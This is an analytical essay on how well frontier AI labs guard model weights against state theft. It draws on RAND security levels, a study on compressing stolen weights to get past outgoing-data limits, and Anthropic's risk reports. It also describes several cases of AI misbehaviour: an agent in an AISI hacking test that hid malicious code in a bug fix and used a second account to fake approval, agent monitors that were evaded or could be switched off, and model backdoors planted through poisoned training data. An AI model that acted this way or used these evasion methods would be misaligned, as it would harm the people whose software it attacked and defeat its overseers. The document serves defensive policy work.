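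When OpenBrain's researchers find the evidence against Agent-4, the main argument for continuing is that the company's lead is only two months. The committee in charge votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's safer model speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The month spent training it narrows the lead enough to prompt the pooling of American chips. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain would have had more time before it needed such measures. The theft does not force OpenBrain to be reckless, but it means that any careful option uses up more of the lead it has left.

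### Whether a stolen model goes stale

One objection is that a stolen model soon loses its value. The technology executive Alvin Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that any advantage based on software is temporary. He points out that the most-used model in the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. He also puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at this figure, which is lower than the estimates from AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI. If he is right about the pace, a leading model becomes second-rate within about six months, whoever has it.

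How long the advantage lasts depends on what the thief can do with the stolen weights. Suppose the rival was six months behind before the theft and one month behind after it. Working on its own at g = 0.6, it would have needed 5 ÷ 0.6, or about eight months, to match the stolen model. If it can only run the copy, its advantage is gone by then. If it can build on the copy, by training it further or using it to speed up research, it stays five months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A company can't learn how to train the next generation from scratch from the weights alone, so the objection is strongest against a thief that knows little about the leader's methods. It is weaker against DeepCent, which has spies and its own skilled researchers.

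Old models can also remain useful. Graylin cites reports that the American military planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, because certifying a newer model for classified work can take more than 12 months. He believes Chinese agencies face much shorter delays. If so, the Chinese military could be using newer AI than the American military even if its stolen model were several months old.

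Most important for safety plans, a stolen model becomes outdated only if the leader keeps building better ones. If the leader pauses development for a year to work on safety and a rival steals its newest model, the rival would catch up as soon as it had the copy running, however large the lead had been when the pause began.

Daniel Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves police forces, takes the opposite view from Graylin and thinks the first country whose models improve themselves may gain a permanent advantage. The two claims can be reconciled, because if the leader keeps accelerating and the rival stays at half its speed, the gap in capability grows without limit while the gap in months stays at one doubling time. But if Francis is right, a theft just before models start improving themselves would do much more damage than one a year earlier, because it would raise the rival's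 speed when speed matters most.

### Too few chips to use it

The shortage of chips is the better objection, because it limits what a thief can do even with a perfect copy. The 90% of computing power that Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China hold together is split very unevenly. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 and 10% in August 2027, when American companies have 70%. Those are forecasts from 2025, but spending plans for 2026 point the same way. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion this year. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned a little over $53 billion over three years, or about a ninth as much per year as the average for the four American companies.

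Running copies of a model takes much less computing power than the experiments that improve it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to the stolen model, and 25% for experiments. A thief with half as many chips could run the same number of copies on 12% of its computing power, but it could not match OpenBrain's experiments, which limit the speed of progress. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each working at about 50 times human speed, but they make its progress on methods only about 50 times faster because they are waiting for experiments to finish.

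So a shortage of chips lowers g but does little to raise d. The table shows how much a lower g helps. Even if the rival were held to a fifth of the leader's speed, the leader would still have to wait six months for a six-month lead. That wait is tolerable if a plan needs the lead next year, but not if it needs the lead now.

A state can also reduce the shortage by pooling its chips. DeepCent gets as far as it does because it ends up with nearly all of China's AI computing power, while American chips remain divided among competitors. China as a whole has half as many chips as OpenBrain, but only a seventh as many as all the American companies together. If the United States also pooled its chips, OpenBrain would have five times as many as DeepCent. Whether the thief's chip shortage protects a lead therefore depends partly on whether the leader's country is willing to merge its own companies.

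Chinese companies have had to learn to do more with each chip. Chan describes models that use only some of their weights for each token and formats that store each weight in half a byte. Such a format would let a model the size of Kimi K3 fit on five to seven top-end chips instead of ten to fifteen, although some research finds that extreme compression makes models worse. Chinese manufacturers also hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, but they lack the best chip-making equipment and waste much of what they produce. A thief could keep the weights until those chips arrive, but the model would be older by then.

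### Whether China is running a different race

Lohn warned Congress against assuming that China shares American companies' goals. Those companies are trying to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, in the hope of systems that can improve themselves, while China cares more about wide use. Chan agrees that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, although DeepSeek and Alibaba sometimes talk about it. The policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and they put particular effort into robots, where China's manufacturing base gives it an advantage.

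Their evidence is good because it includes choices that limit China's own access to American AI technology. China blocks American AI services. By Lohn's April 2026 testimony, it had also bought none of the advanced American chips that Washington had agreed to sell it in late 2025, apparently to protect its own chipmakers. A government in a desperate race for AGI would probably have bought them.

If this is right, China would probably put a stolen model into products. Chinese companies could use it to train small, cheap models for phones and factories, and Lohn expects theft to strengthen Chinese industry and take customers from American companies. China would use fewer chips for research, so g in the formula would be low and the American lead in capability would recover fairly quickly. That would be good for a plan that uses the lead for safety work but worse for one that uses it as leverage,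 since a government that does not much want superintelligence will not give up much for a share of it.

Beijing's distrust of foreign AI would also delay its use of a stolen model. Lohn notes that, according to American research, as few as 250 training documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that China worries about the views and triggers a foreign developer might build in. A cautious thief would test the stolen model before using it for anything important. If testing raised d from one month to three, the wait for a six-month lead would fall from 12.5 months to 7.5.

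But the objection describes current policy, and policy can change faster than a lead can be rebuilt. Lohn himself thinks China's motives for theft are growing, because the best models are becoming useful for hacking. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be worth stealing even without the model. Graylin stresses how fiercely Chinese companies compete with one another, but he accepts that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. In *AI 2027*, China's leader distrusts software companies until mid-2026, then nationalises AI research within a year. And a government that does not want to build superintelligence may still want to stop another country from being the only one that has it, and stealing a model is a cheap way to do that. The objection is therefore a reason to expect a rival to move more slowly after a theft, but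 only a weak reason to expect no theft.

### Unnoticed thefts, old models and public leaks

In *AI 2027*, a monitoring system detects the theft on the morning it happens. An undetected theft could do more harm. Suppose the leader was six months ahead and did not notice that its weights had been stolen, and both sides then worked for six months at the speeds used above. The leader would think it was 8.4 months ahead, but its real lead would be 3.4 months. It might then decide to stop for a year of safety work, expecting the rival to need 14 months to catch up. The rival would actually catch up in less than six months.

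An undetected thief could also steal each new checkpoint as it appears and keep the lead close to d. The Chinese officers in the story, by contrast, agonise over when to steal because they expect only one chance. Tests of publicly released models wouldn't reveal repeated theft unless the thief released something suspiciously good. The leader would then be bargaining without knowing the true gap, which its rival would know.

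A model one generation old is a much smaller loss. Stealing it improves the rival's position only if the model's lag behind the leader's latest work, plus the time needed to set it up, is shorter than the rival's existing lag. If the old model is eight months behind and takes a month to set up, a rival that is only six months behind gains nothing in general ability. It would probably do better with free downloadable models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that now publish the weights of highly capable systems.

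There are two exceptions. The old model may be unusually good at something the free models do badly, such as hacking. Or the leader may have kept its best models private, so that even the previous one is ahead of everything on the market. In the story, when Agent-2 first triples the pace of research, the latest version of Agent-1 can still double it. A thief that had stolen Agent-1 would have had two-thirds of the leader's research speed-up, a substantial gain if its own models gave it much less.

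If someone posted the leader's weights online, every rival would immediately be d months behind, and the rivals with the most chips would gain the most. Most of those rivals are American. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies together have about five times DeepCent's computing power. A public leak would therefore shrink the leading company's advantage over its competitors more than America's advantage over China, though it would shrink both. Nobody could withdraw the weights, and users could remove the model's safeguards. The damage would be greatest in areas where free models are still weak. In a test by AISI and CAISI that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models managed it six or seven times.

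A leak could also slow the leader by cutting the income that pays for its research. Francis makes this argument about Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published deliberately. He writes that a company that only runs someone else's free model can charge less because it has no research to pay for. If lost sales slowed the leader by a fifth while the rival kept its speed, then with the earlier figures g would rise from 0.6 to 0.75 and the wait for a six-month lead would grow from 12.5 months to about 19. A theft might have a smaller effect, because companies that fear lawsuits would probably be slower to sell a stolen model than one its owner gave away.

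Francis proposes that the US government pay for training the most capable models and not sell access to their full abilities. That would protect the leader's research budget from cheap copies. But it would give other governments the motive to steal them that Lohn saw with the unreleased Mythos.

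## What it takes to keep a state's spies out

A determined government can put far more people, money and patience into stealing an unreleased model than a criminal gang can, so whether a laboratory is secure depends on who is trying to get in. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It graded attackers by what they can do, listed the ways they could reach a model's weights and described the protection that would stop each grade.

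### Five grades of attacker

Each grade of attacker can do everything the grade below it can. RAND's five security levels correspond to these grades, so a laboratory at SL3 should stop attackers up to the third grade.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | No number set |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | No number set |
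| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

States occupy the top two grades, which differ mostly in how much priority the state gives an operation. The leading countries can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give only a handful top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first public standard for the top level, describes a top-priority operation as the equivalent of 1,000 specialists whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. They work for years with up to $1 billion and use access the state has built up over decades.

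A state would hardly have spent that much to steal GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train. But if training costs have since grown 2 to 3.5 times a year, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, a leading model three years later would cost between $600 million and $3.3 billion. A top-priority theft would then cost roughly as much as the training run, and would become a better deal each year. The thief also avoids paying for the experiments behind the model and can reuse hacking tools it has already paid for.

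A layer of defence counts as independent if it should hold even when attackers have defeated all the others. If a state could break any single layer half the time, it would get through two independent layers in 25% of attempts, four in about 6% and eight in 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, and one corrupt administrator or compromised supplier may let attackers through several at once.

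### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised software on the company's machines, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less well-guarded copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or using a model's answers to build an imitation of it. The remaining four are getting at data on networks that should be inaccessible, entering buildings, working through suppliers, and recruiting, coercing or planting people.

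Most of these routes have been used in real attacks. RAND included a route if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker targeting an average technology company. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the first three grades but feasible for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

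Strong security in one category does not make up for weak security in another, because a spy can reach the weights through any one weakness. A laboratory with excellent software security can still lose a model to a bribed employee.

The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking. They disagreed most about methods that few attackers use, such as picking up the faint signals that computers give off, or exploiting a large stock of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Mostly states use these methods, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that matter most here. The scores are more likely to be too low than too high, because many of the national security experts said that the public had never heard of the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about.

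### From stopping criminals to stopping states

At SL3, a laboratory has to protect the weights from its own staff. RAND leaves insiders, people who use their legitimate access to steal or leak what the laboratory protects, out of SL2, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. An SL3 laboratory keeps the weights in a few central places and lets staff use them only through restricted software or in a locked-down room. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights. Some of the experts thought the number of people with any access to the weights also had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. SL3 should stop a disgruntled engineer or a criminal group, but not an intelligence agency with a large stock of software flaws that are not publicly known.

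SL4 should stop the agency's routine operations. At this level, the laboratory builds its key protections into hardware instead of trusting software or general-purpose machines at critical points. It stores the weights on a physically separate system with a few tightly controlled connections. It needs a security team of about 100 people who can veto product decisions, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hackers first-hand. SL4 does not stop the same agency once its government has made the model one of its top priorities.

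At SL5, the laboratory keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the internet or to less protected systems. It buys software and hardware only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own, and it protects the weights as strictly as a government protects Top Secret material. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so if a critical system fails, nobody may plug in an outside device to repair it.

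RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. It also judged that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a problem for companies that make their money selling access to their models online.

### How fast a file can leave

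Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the file is so large. A thief who gets past every other defence still has to move terabytes out of the building, and the laboratory can limit how quickly data leaves:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ permitted rate of outgoing data.

RAND proposes limits on outgoing data at all three upper security levels. At SL3, staff who run their own code on the weights might be allowed to take out less than 1% of the file's size a year. At SL4, all network connections out of the protected set-up might together carry up to 5% of the file's size a year, with the limit enforced by hardware. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network.

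Kimi K3's weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A thief taking 50 gigabytes a month would need 112 months, or more than nine years, to copy them all, and few plans need a lead to last that long.

That calculation assumes the thief must take the whole file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that a much smaller copy may be enough. Companies compress models to cut running costs, but the compressed version has to work straight away, which limits how much they can shrink it. A thief can accept a copy that works badly at first and repair it afterwards with a little extra training. In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights about sixteenfold, then repaired it using roughly 0.01% as much text as its original training had used. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from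 56.5% to 54.9%.

The table applies sixteenfold compression to the 5.6-terabyte model, which brings it down to 350 gigabytes.

| Limit | Whole file | Compressed sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1% of the file's size a year | 100 years | 6 years 3 months |
| SL4: 5% of the file's size a year | 20 years | 15 months |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 9 years 4 months | 7 months |

SL5 looks weaker than SL4 here because its limit is a fixed amount, which for this file comes to nearly 11% a year. For a file larger than 12 terabytes, SL5 would have the stricter limit. SL5 also requires several people to approve each transfer. A thief would have to use the entire allowance for seven months, leaving nothing for legitimate work, which somebody would notice. If the thief used only a tenth of the allowance to avoid notice, the theft would take 70 months.

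The time a thief needs to copy a model adds to the model's age when the rival gets it, and so to d, the rival's delay just after a theft. A rival that is six months behind gains nothing in general ability from a copy that takes seven months to extract. A limit of 50 gigabytes a month on outgoing data would therefore barely protect a lead of the present size. If thieves could not compress the weights, the limit could be sixteen times higher and give the same protection.

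A pause weakens this protection because the leader's best model does not become outdated while the thief copies it. To stop the thief from getting the full 350-gigabyte copy out during a year of safety work, the limit would have to be below about 29 gigabytes a month.

The evidence for such strong compression comes from small models. The main experiment compressed the weights about fourteenfold, from 16 bits each to 1.15. On a model with seven billion weights, compression of about tenfold cut the test score from 70.5% to 48.5%, though Brown and colleagues used only a twentieth as much text for the repair. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test how well the model worked. Nobody has published a test on a model of frontier size. If larger models do compress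 better, as these measurements suggest, the table's last column makes the defender's position look better than it is.

RAND had partly allowed for this. It advised laboratories to assume, when setting limits, that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, the SL4 limit falls to 0.5% of the file's size a year, and sending out the compressed copy takes 12.5 years. The RAND experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

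An online service is harder to protect because it sends out a great deal of data by design. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who has already broken into a public service's servers and hides the weights in a small share of its ordinary traffic. Under their assumptions, copying a 3.6-terabyte model from a text-only service would take about 6,000 days, or about 190 days if the weights were compressed 32-fold. With an assumed 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 1 in 400 to 83%. If the service also sent each user one picture a day, the thief could copy the compressed weights in less than four days. These figures depend heavily on guesses, and the calculation leaves out the added risk of detection when a thief sends out more data each day.

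### Defences against a compressed copy

Brown and colleagues also tested three defences in the model itself. One trained the weights to be harder to compress, but the gain was only 3–10%. Another kept rearranging the weights, without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. They found that an attacker could undo much of the rearranging, although recovering a whole model was much harder than recovering a single layer.

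The third defence, a forensic watermark, worked best. It is a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where that copy existed. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, though Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. A watermark does not stop a theft, and it could reveal one the owner had missed only if the owner got hold of the stolen weights. A state could prevent that by running the copy in secret.

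Limits on outgoing data therefore remain the main defence of this kind. Brown and colleagues call them one of the most straightforward and effective options but did not test them. Their results suggest that a laboratory could strengthen a limit by basing it on the model's compressed size, and by keeping pictures, sound and video off the machines that hold the weights so that those machines need to send out only text.

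### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

A laboratory can also try to make sure that no readable copy of the weights exists outside the chips that use them. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected area, where the calculation happens. The RAND experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a strategic next step. In 2024, however, the versions on AI chips were not ready for large-scale use and did not protect against physical attacks on the chip. By March 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial products were still not designed to withstand physical attacks. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also depended on the computer's main processor for part of their protection.

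RAND's more ambitious proposal is a sealed device that stores the weights and never releases them. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already protect their secret keys with devices that use a key on request but have no function for revealing it. A device for AI would answer questions and allow some further training, which its makers would have to restrict because a long series of well-chosen requests might otherwise reveal the weights. RAND considers the device more robust than its other options, since even the laboratory's own staff could not read the weights. It would also let a laboratory sell access to a model without giving up SL5, but somebody has to develop it first.

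*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do, drawing on help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranks a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Putting deterrence first suggests that the researchers do not expect technical protections to be enough. Some of them work for companies that sell AI security services, as the paper discloses, though neither hardware nor deterrence is those companies' main business.

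### A first standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The task force works with laboratory executives, chip providers, data-centre operators and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, who do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

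The draft describes two zones. The outer zone is an isolated network for building, training and internally using models. It occupies windowless rooms with shielding against stray radio signals, double doors at every entrance and no wireless devices. It may cover several sites, but any link between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

The most sensitive models are kept only in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. AI systems that carry out research run their experiments in the outer zone, away from the weights. A physical limit on outgoing data, which the laboratory sets according to the size of its model, should hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. The limit works only if a model is much larger than the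 answers it needs to send out, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest shrinking the answers, for example by removing the model's reasoning before they leave.

This design would make it hard to train one model across several sites, because large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be infeasible. They name two other unsolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and nobody can reliably detect data that an attacker has doctored to corrupt a model, even though laboratories must keep bringing in outside data.

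The first version concentrates on work that has to begin years ahead. Secure buildings and chip security features take years to develop, and companies need time to build a vetting system. A laboratory has to persuade chip makers to include the security features while they are still designing the product. The task force's six-month switch-on depends on all this being finished. A government that started late would need about 12 months, by Dean's estimate for a top-priority effort, which is roughly as long as the shortest lead in Anthropic's better future.

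The timing is tight even if the task force meets its target. The task force designed the standard mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028.

### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies won't reach that level on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security loses ground to competitors that don't. He proposes that the White House coordinate a national effort over two to three years.

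Agencies that already have the skills would do much of the work. The National Security Agency would help companies audit their software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for ways to rewrite insecure code and prove that software behaves as it should. The government would release some of its anti-tampering technology, which it has sometimes kept from industry. The government's civilian cybersecurity agency and a Pentagon counterintelligence agency would work out how to screen staff, possibly with changes to employment law like those made for nuclear plants. Government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses before foreign hackers do.

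The largest item is a full-scale SL5 data centre, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy to start with small pilot data centres that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be too dangerous to let anyone steal. The full-scale centre would follow. The government would own it and run it in partnership with companies, much as the Department of Energy's national laboratories work.

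Under Nevo's proposal, the government and companies would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. Developing the tools would not slow AI research, but using them might, because they would slow many everyday tasks. The preparation is worthwhile only if somebody can recognise in time that a model needs this protection, since a state may try to steal a model before the laboratory has decided to protect it.

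### How much SL5 would promise

RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that one could plausibly claim would thwart *most* top-priority operations. Suppose it stopped 90% of them. A state that mounted one such operation a year would have a 10% chance of succeeding within one year, 19% within two and 41% within five. The 90% figure is only illustrative, but because the risk accumulates, SL5 suits a plan that needs its lead for a year or two better than one that needs to stay ahead indefinitely.

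Nobody knows how much security would be enough. No laboratory has shown SL5 in operation, and Nevo writes that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority attack. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to such an attack.

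Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. Isolation alone is not enough either, since getting into isolated networks is one of the 38 routes. But thefts from other targets do not settle whether weights can be protected, because stealing several terabytes through a narrow connection takes much longer than stealing a few documents or a password. A defence that only delays the thief can still protect a lead if the delay is longer than the plan needs.

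RAND's security levels cover only the weights. They leave out the model's design, partly because an engineer can carry it out of the building in their head. Thiergart and colleagues include research secrets among the things SL5 should protect, but a limit on outgoing data does little to stop someone from sharing a secret in conversation.

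## How well the leading laboratories are protected

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears able to keep out a determined state. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with security assessments of the companies, reported that both were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals, industrial spies and insiders. Reuters could not independently verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company, according to its summary in Daily Sabah.

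Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic. She said on the record that neither was "even fully" at SL3 and that this was well below what a company needs against a country like China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories' spending on security does not match their statements about the dangers of AI and that they "should frankly be required" to do much more (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

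Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, because an outsider can't see how many employees can copy the weights or how fast data can leave the company. But an assessor without access can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, so the true rating could be lower or higher.

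For plans that need a lead over China, it hardly matters whether the companies are at SL3 or just below it, because either level falls short of SL4, the lowest meant to stop states. If each attempt had a one-in-four chance of getting through SL3's two layers of defence, a state would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. These odds are only illustrative, but the leading states can make far more than four attempts a year.

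### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic's own account comes close to the newspaper's. The company protects its stronger models under a standard it calls ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, which is separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 should protect weights from most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal gangs, political hackers and corporate spies. It leaves out three groups:

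1. State programmes that single out Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider.
2. About ten other groups that have a state's resources or backing and can exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about.
3. "Sophisticated insiders".

The third group is larger than its name suggests, because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It includes anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, even an engineer with no espionage skills. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so by Anthropic's own definition ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point.

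Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks remain out of scope, and Anthropic says that no developer of leading models, itself included, can currently stop them. Faisal adds that the company called its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 not good enough, and said it was investing heavily to improve it. That assessment covers every leading model Anthropic has released since Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025.

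### Ten controls

Both Risk Reports list the same ten controls on weights, which the February report describes in most detail.

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down any bulk transfer from sensitive systems, so that staff have more time to notice it |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve each request for access to weights |
| Approved software only | Stops employees' devices from running programs that Anthropic has not cleared |
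| Hardware security keys | Protect logins from fake websites that collect passwords |
| Approved devices only | Let only company-managed devices log in to systems that hold weights |
| Storage restrictions | Stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's control |
| Hourly logins | Make holders of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour |
| Separated networks | Make it harder for a break-in to spread to more sensitive systems |
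| Central monitoring | Collects activity records in one place and flags unusual patterns |
| Location checks | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials |

Four of the ten controls (the keys, the approved devices, the hourly logins and the location checks) mainly make stolen credentials less useful. Criminals often get in with stolen credentials, so these are sensible priorities for a company defending against crime. They do much less against a state, which can also recruit an employee or tamper with a supplier's equipment. None of the ten puts the weights on an isolated network.

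The list doesn't include the size of the limit on outgoing data, which determines how well the control works. To delay the theft of a compressed 350-gigabyte copy by six months, roughly the present American lead, Anthropic would have to keep outgoing data below about 2 gigabytes a day. The August report attaches caveats to six of the ten controls, but Anthropic blacked out the caveats in the public version, which also doesn't identify the six controls. Some secrecy is justified because the caveats might help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the limit on outgoing data is one of the six.

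AI coding agents may weaken the rule on approved software, because an approved agent writes and runs new code. According to the February report, most Anthropic employees let the company's own agent make code changes and run simple commands without checking each one. An attacker who took control of such an agent might not need to install anything.

Anthropic monitors what its agents do, mainly to catch AI systems that misbehave. According to rud.is, the August report shows that the monitors check anywhere from 0.02% to all of internal traffic, depending on the kind, and staff have simple ways to switch the monitoring off. Earlier in the year, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. These monitors are separate from the ones that guard the weights, but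 a thief working through an agent would have to get past both.

### Several copies of the same weights

A thief needs only the least protected copy of a model. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so the security of the model's weights depends partly on those companies. Anthropic also has versions of Claude for national security work, which run on Amazon's networks for Secret and Top Secret data and can be used only by people with security clearances. In February the strongest of these was a further-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic presumed that its abilities were similar to those of the commercial model. A spy who wanted those abilities would therefore have had little reason to break into a classified network instead of stealing a commercial copy.

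The same problem affects Anthropic's most dangerous models. The company offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations because of its hacking ability, but sells Fable 5 to the public. According to rud.is, the two have identical weights. Fable 5 also has filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole its weights could run them without the filters and would then have Mythos 5 without an invitation.

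A model that Anthropic uses only internally is easier to guard, because the company can keep it in fewer places. Anthropic has at least one such model, which it calls Model 2. The August report describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A plan that depends on a lead would gain most from extra protection for a model like this, since it is ahead of anything a rival can buy or download. But ASL-3 would not cover an attack by a state, even on a model like this.

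### Why defence is getting harder

Anthropic expects protecting its models to become more difficult. One of the three reasons rud.is reports from the August appendix is that the company keeps adding computing power from different suppliers, some with weaker security than others. This follows from the race for chips, because a leader that rents every data centre it can get increases its lead in computing power but also gives spies more places to look for the weights.

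Secondly, AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. In August, AISI reported that it had run one hacking test 122 times between 25 and 28 July, with the models' safeguards off and internet access allowed. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, submitting the fix from one account and using a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved it. The agent had picked the wrong target, but attackers commonly use this method to reach a company through its software suppliers. Anthropic's two-person rule should be harder to fool, since both people need company devices and hardware keys, but the many outside projects whose code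 a laboratory uses often have no such protection.

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to Mythos to secure important software, found 10,000 critical flaws in one month, according to The Next Web. Whether this helps depends on how quickly the flaws are fixed.

The third reason is that Anthropic is making legitimate access to Claude less useful to competitors, which makes stealing the weights more attractive in comparison. It is checking its customers more closely and making it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. The policy paper Anthropic published in May asks the government to curb distillation but makes no recommendation on protecting weights. If the curbs work, China will have more reason to steal a model, and Anthropic admits that it can't yet stop a state from doing so.

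### OpenAI and the other developers

According to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that protecting its models was a core priority and that it used several layers of defence, some of which relied on AI. In Politis's account, OpenAI did not claim a particular security level or say which attackers its defences would stop. Anthropic replied that protecting advanced models was a matter of national security on which companies and governments must work together. Rosen also wants the government more involved. Mehta reports that companies would benefit from its specialist knowledge and its classified assessments of who is trying to break in.

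Neither the two sources nor Rosen rated Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's statement that no developer can stop a state covers all three, but Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems. Google has guarded valuable data for much longer than Anthropic has existed and may well be better at it, but basing a plan on that without an outside assessment would be rash.

The laboratories also differ in how much they disclose. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. Anthropic features in most of the incidents below, which probably reflects its openness more than its security. It says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

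### What outsiders have taken so far

| When | What happened | What outsiders got | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release of Mythos | Anthropic left draft material about the model where the public could reach it | The drafts, but no weights | Fortune contacted the company |
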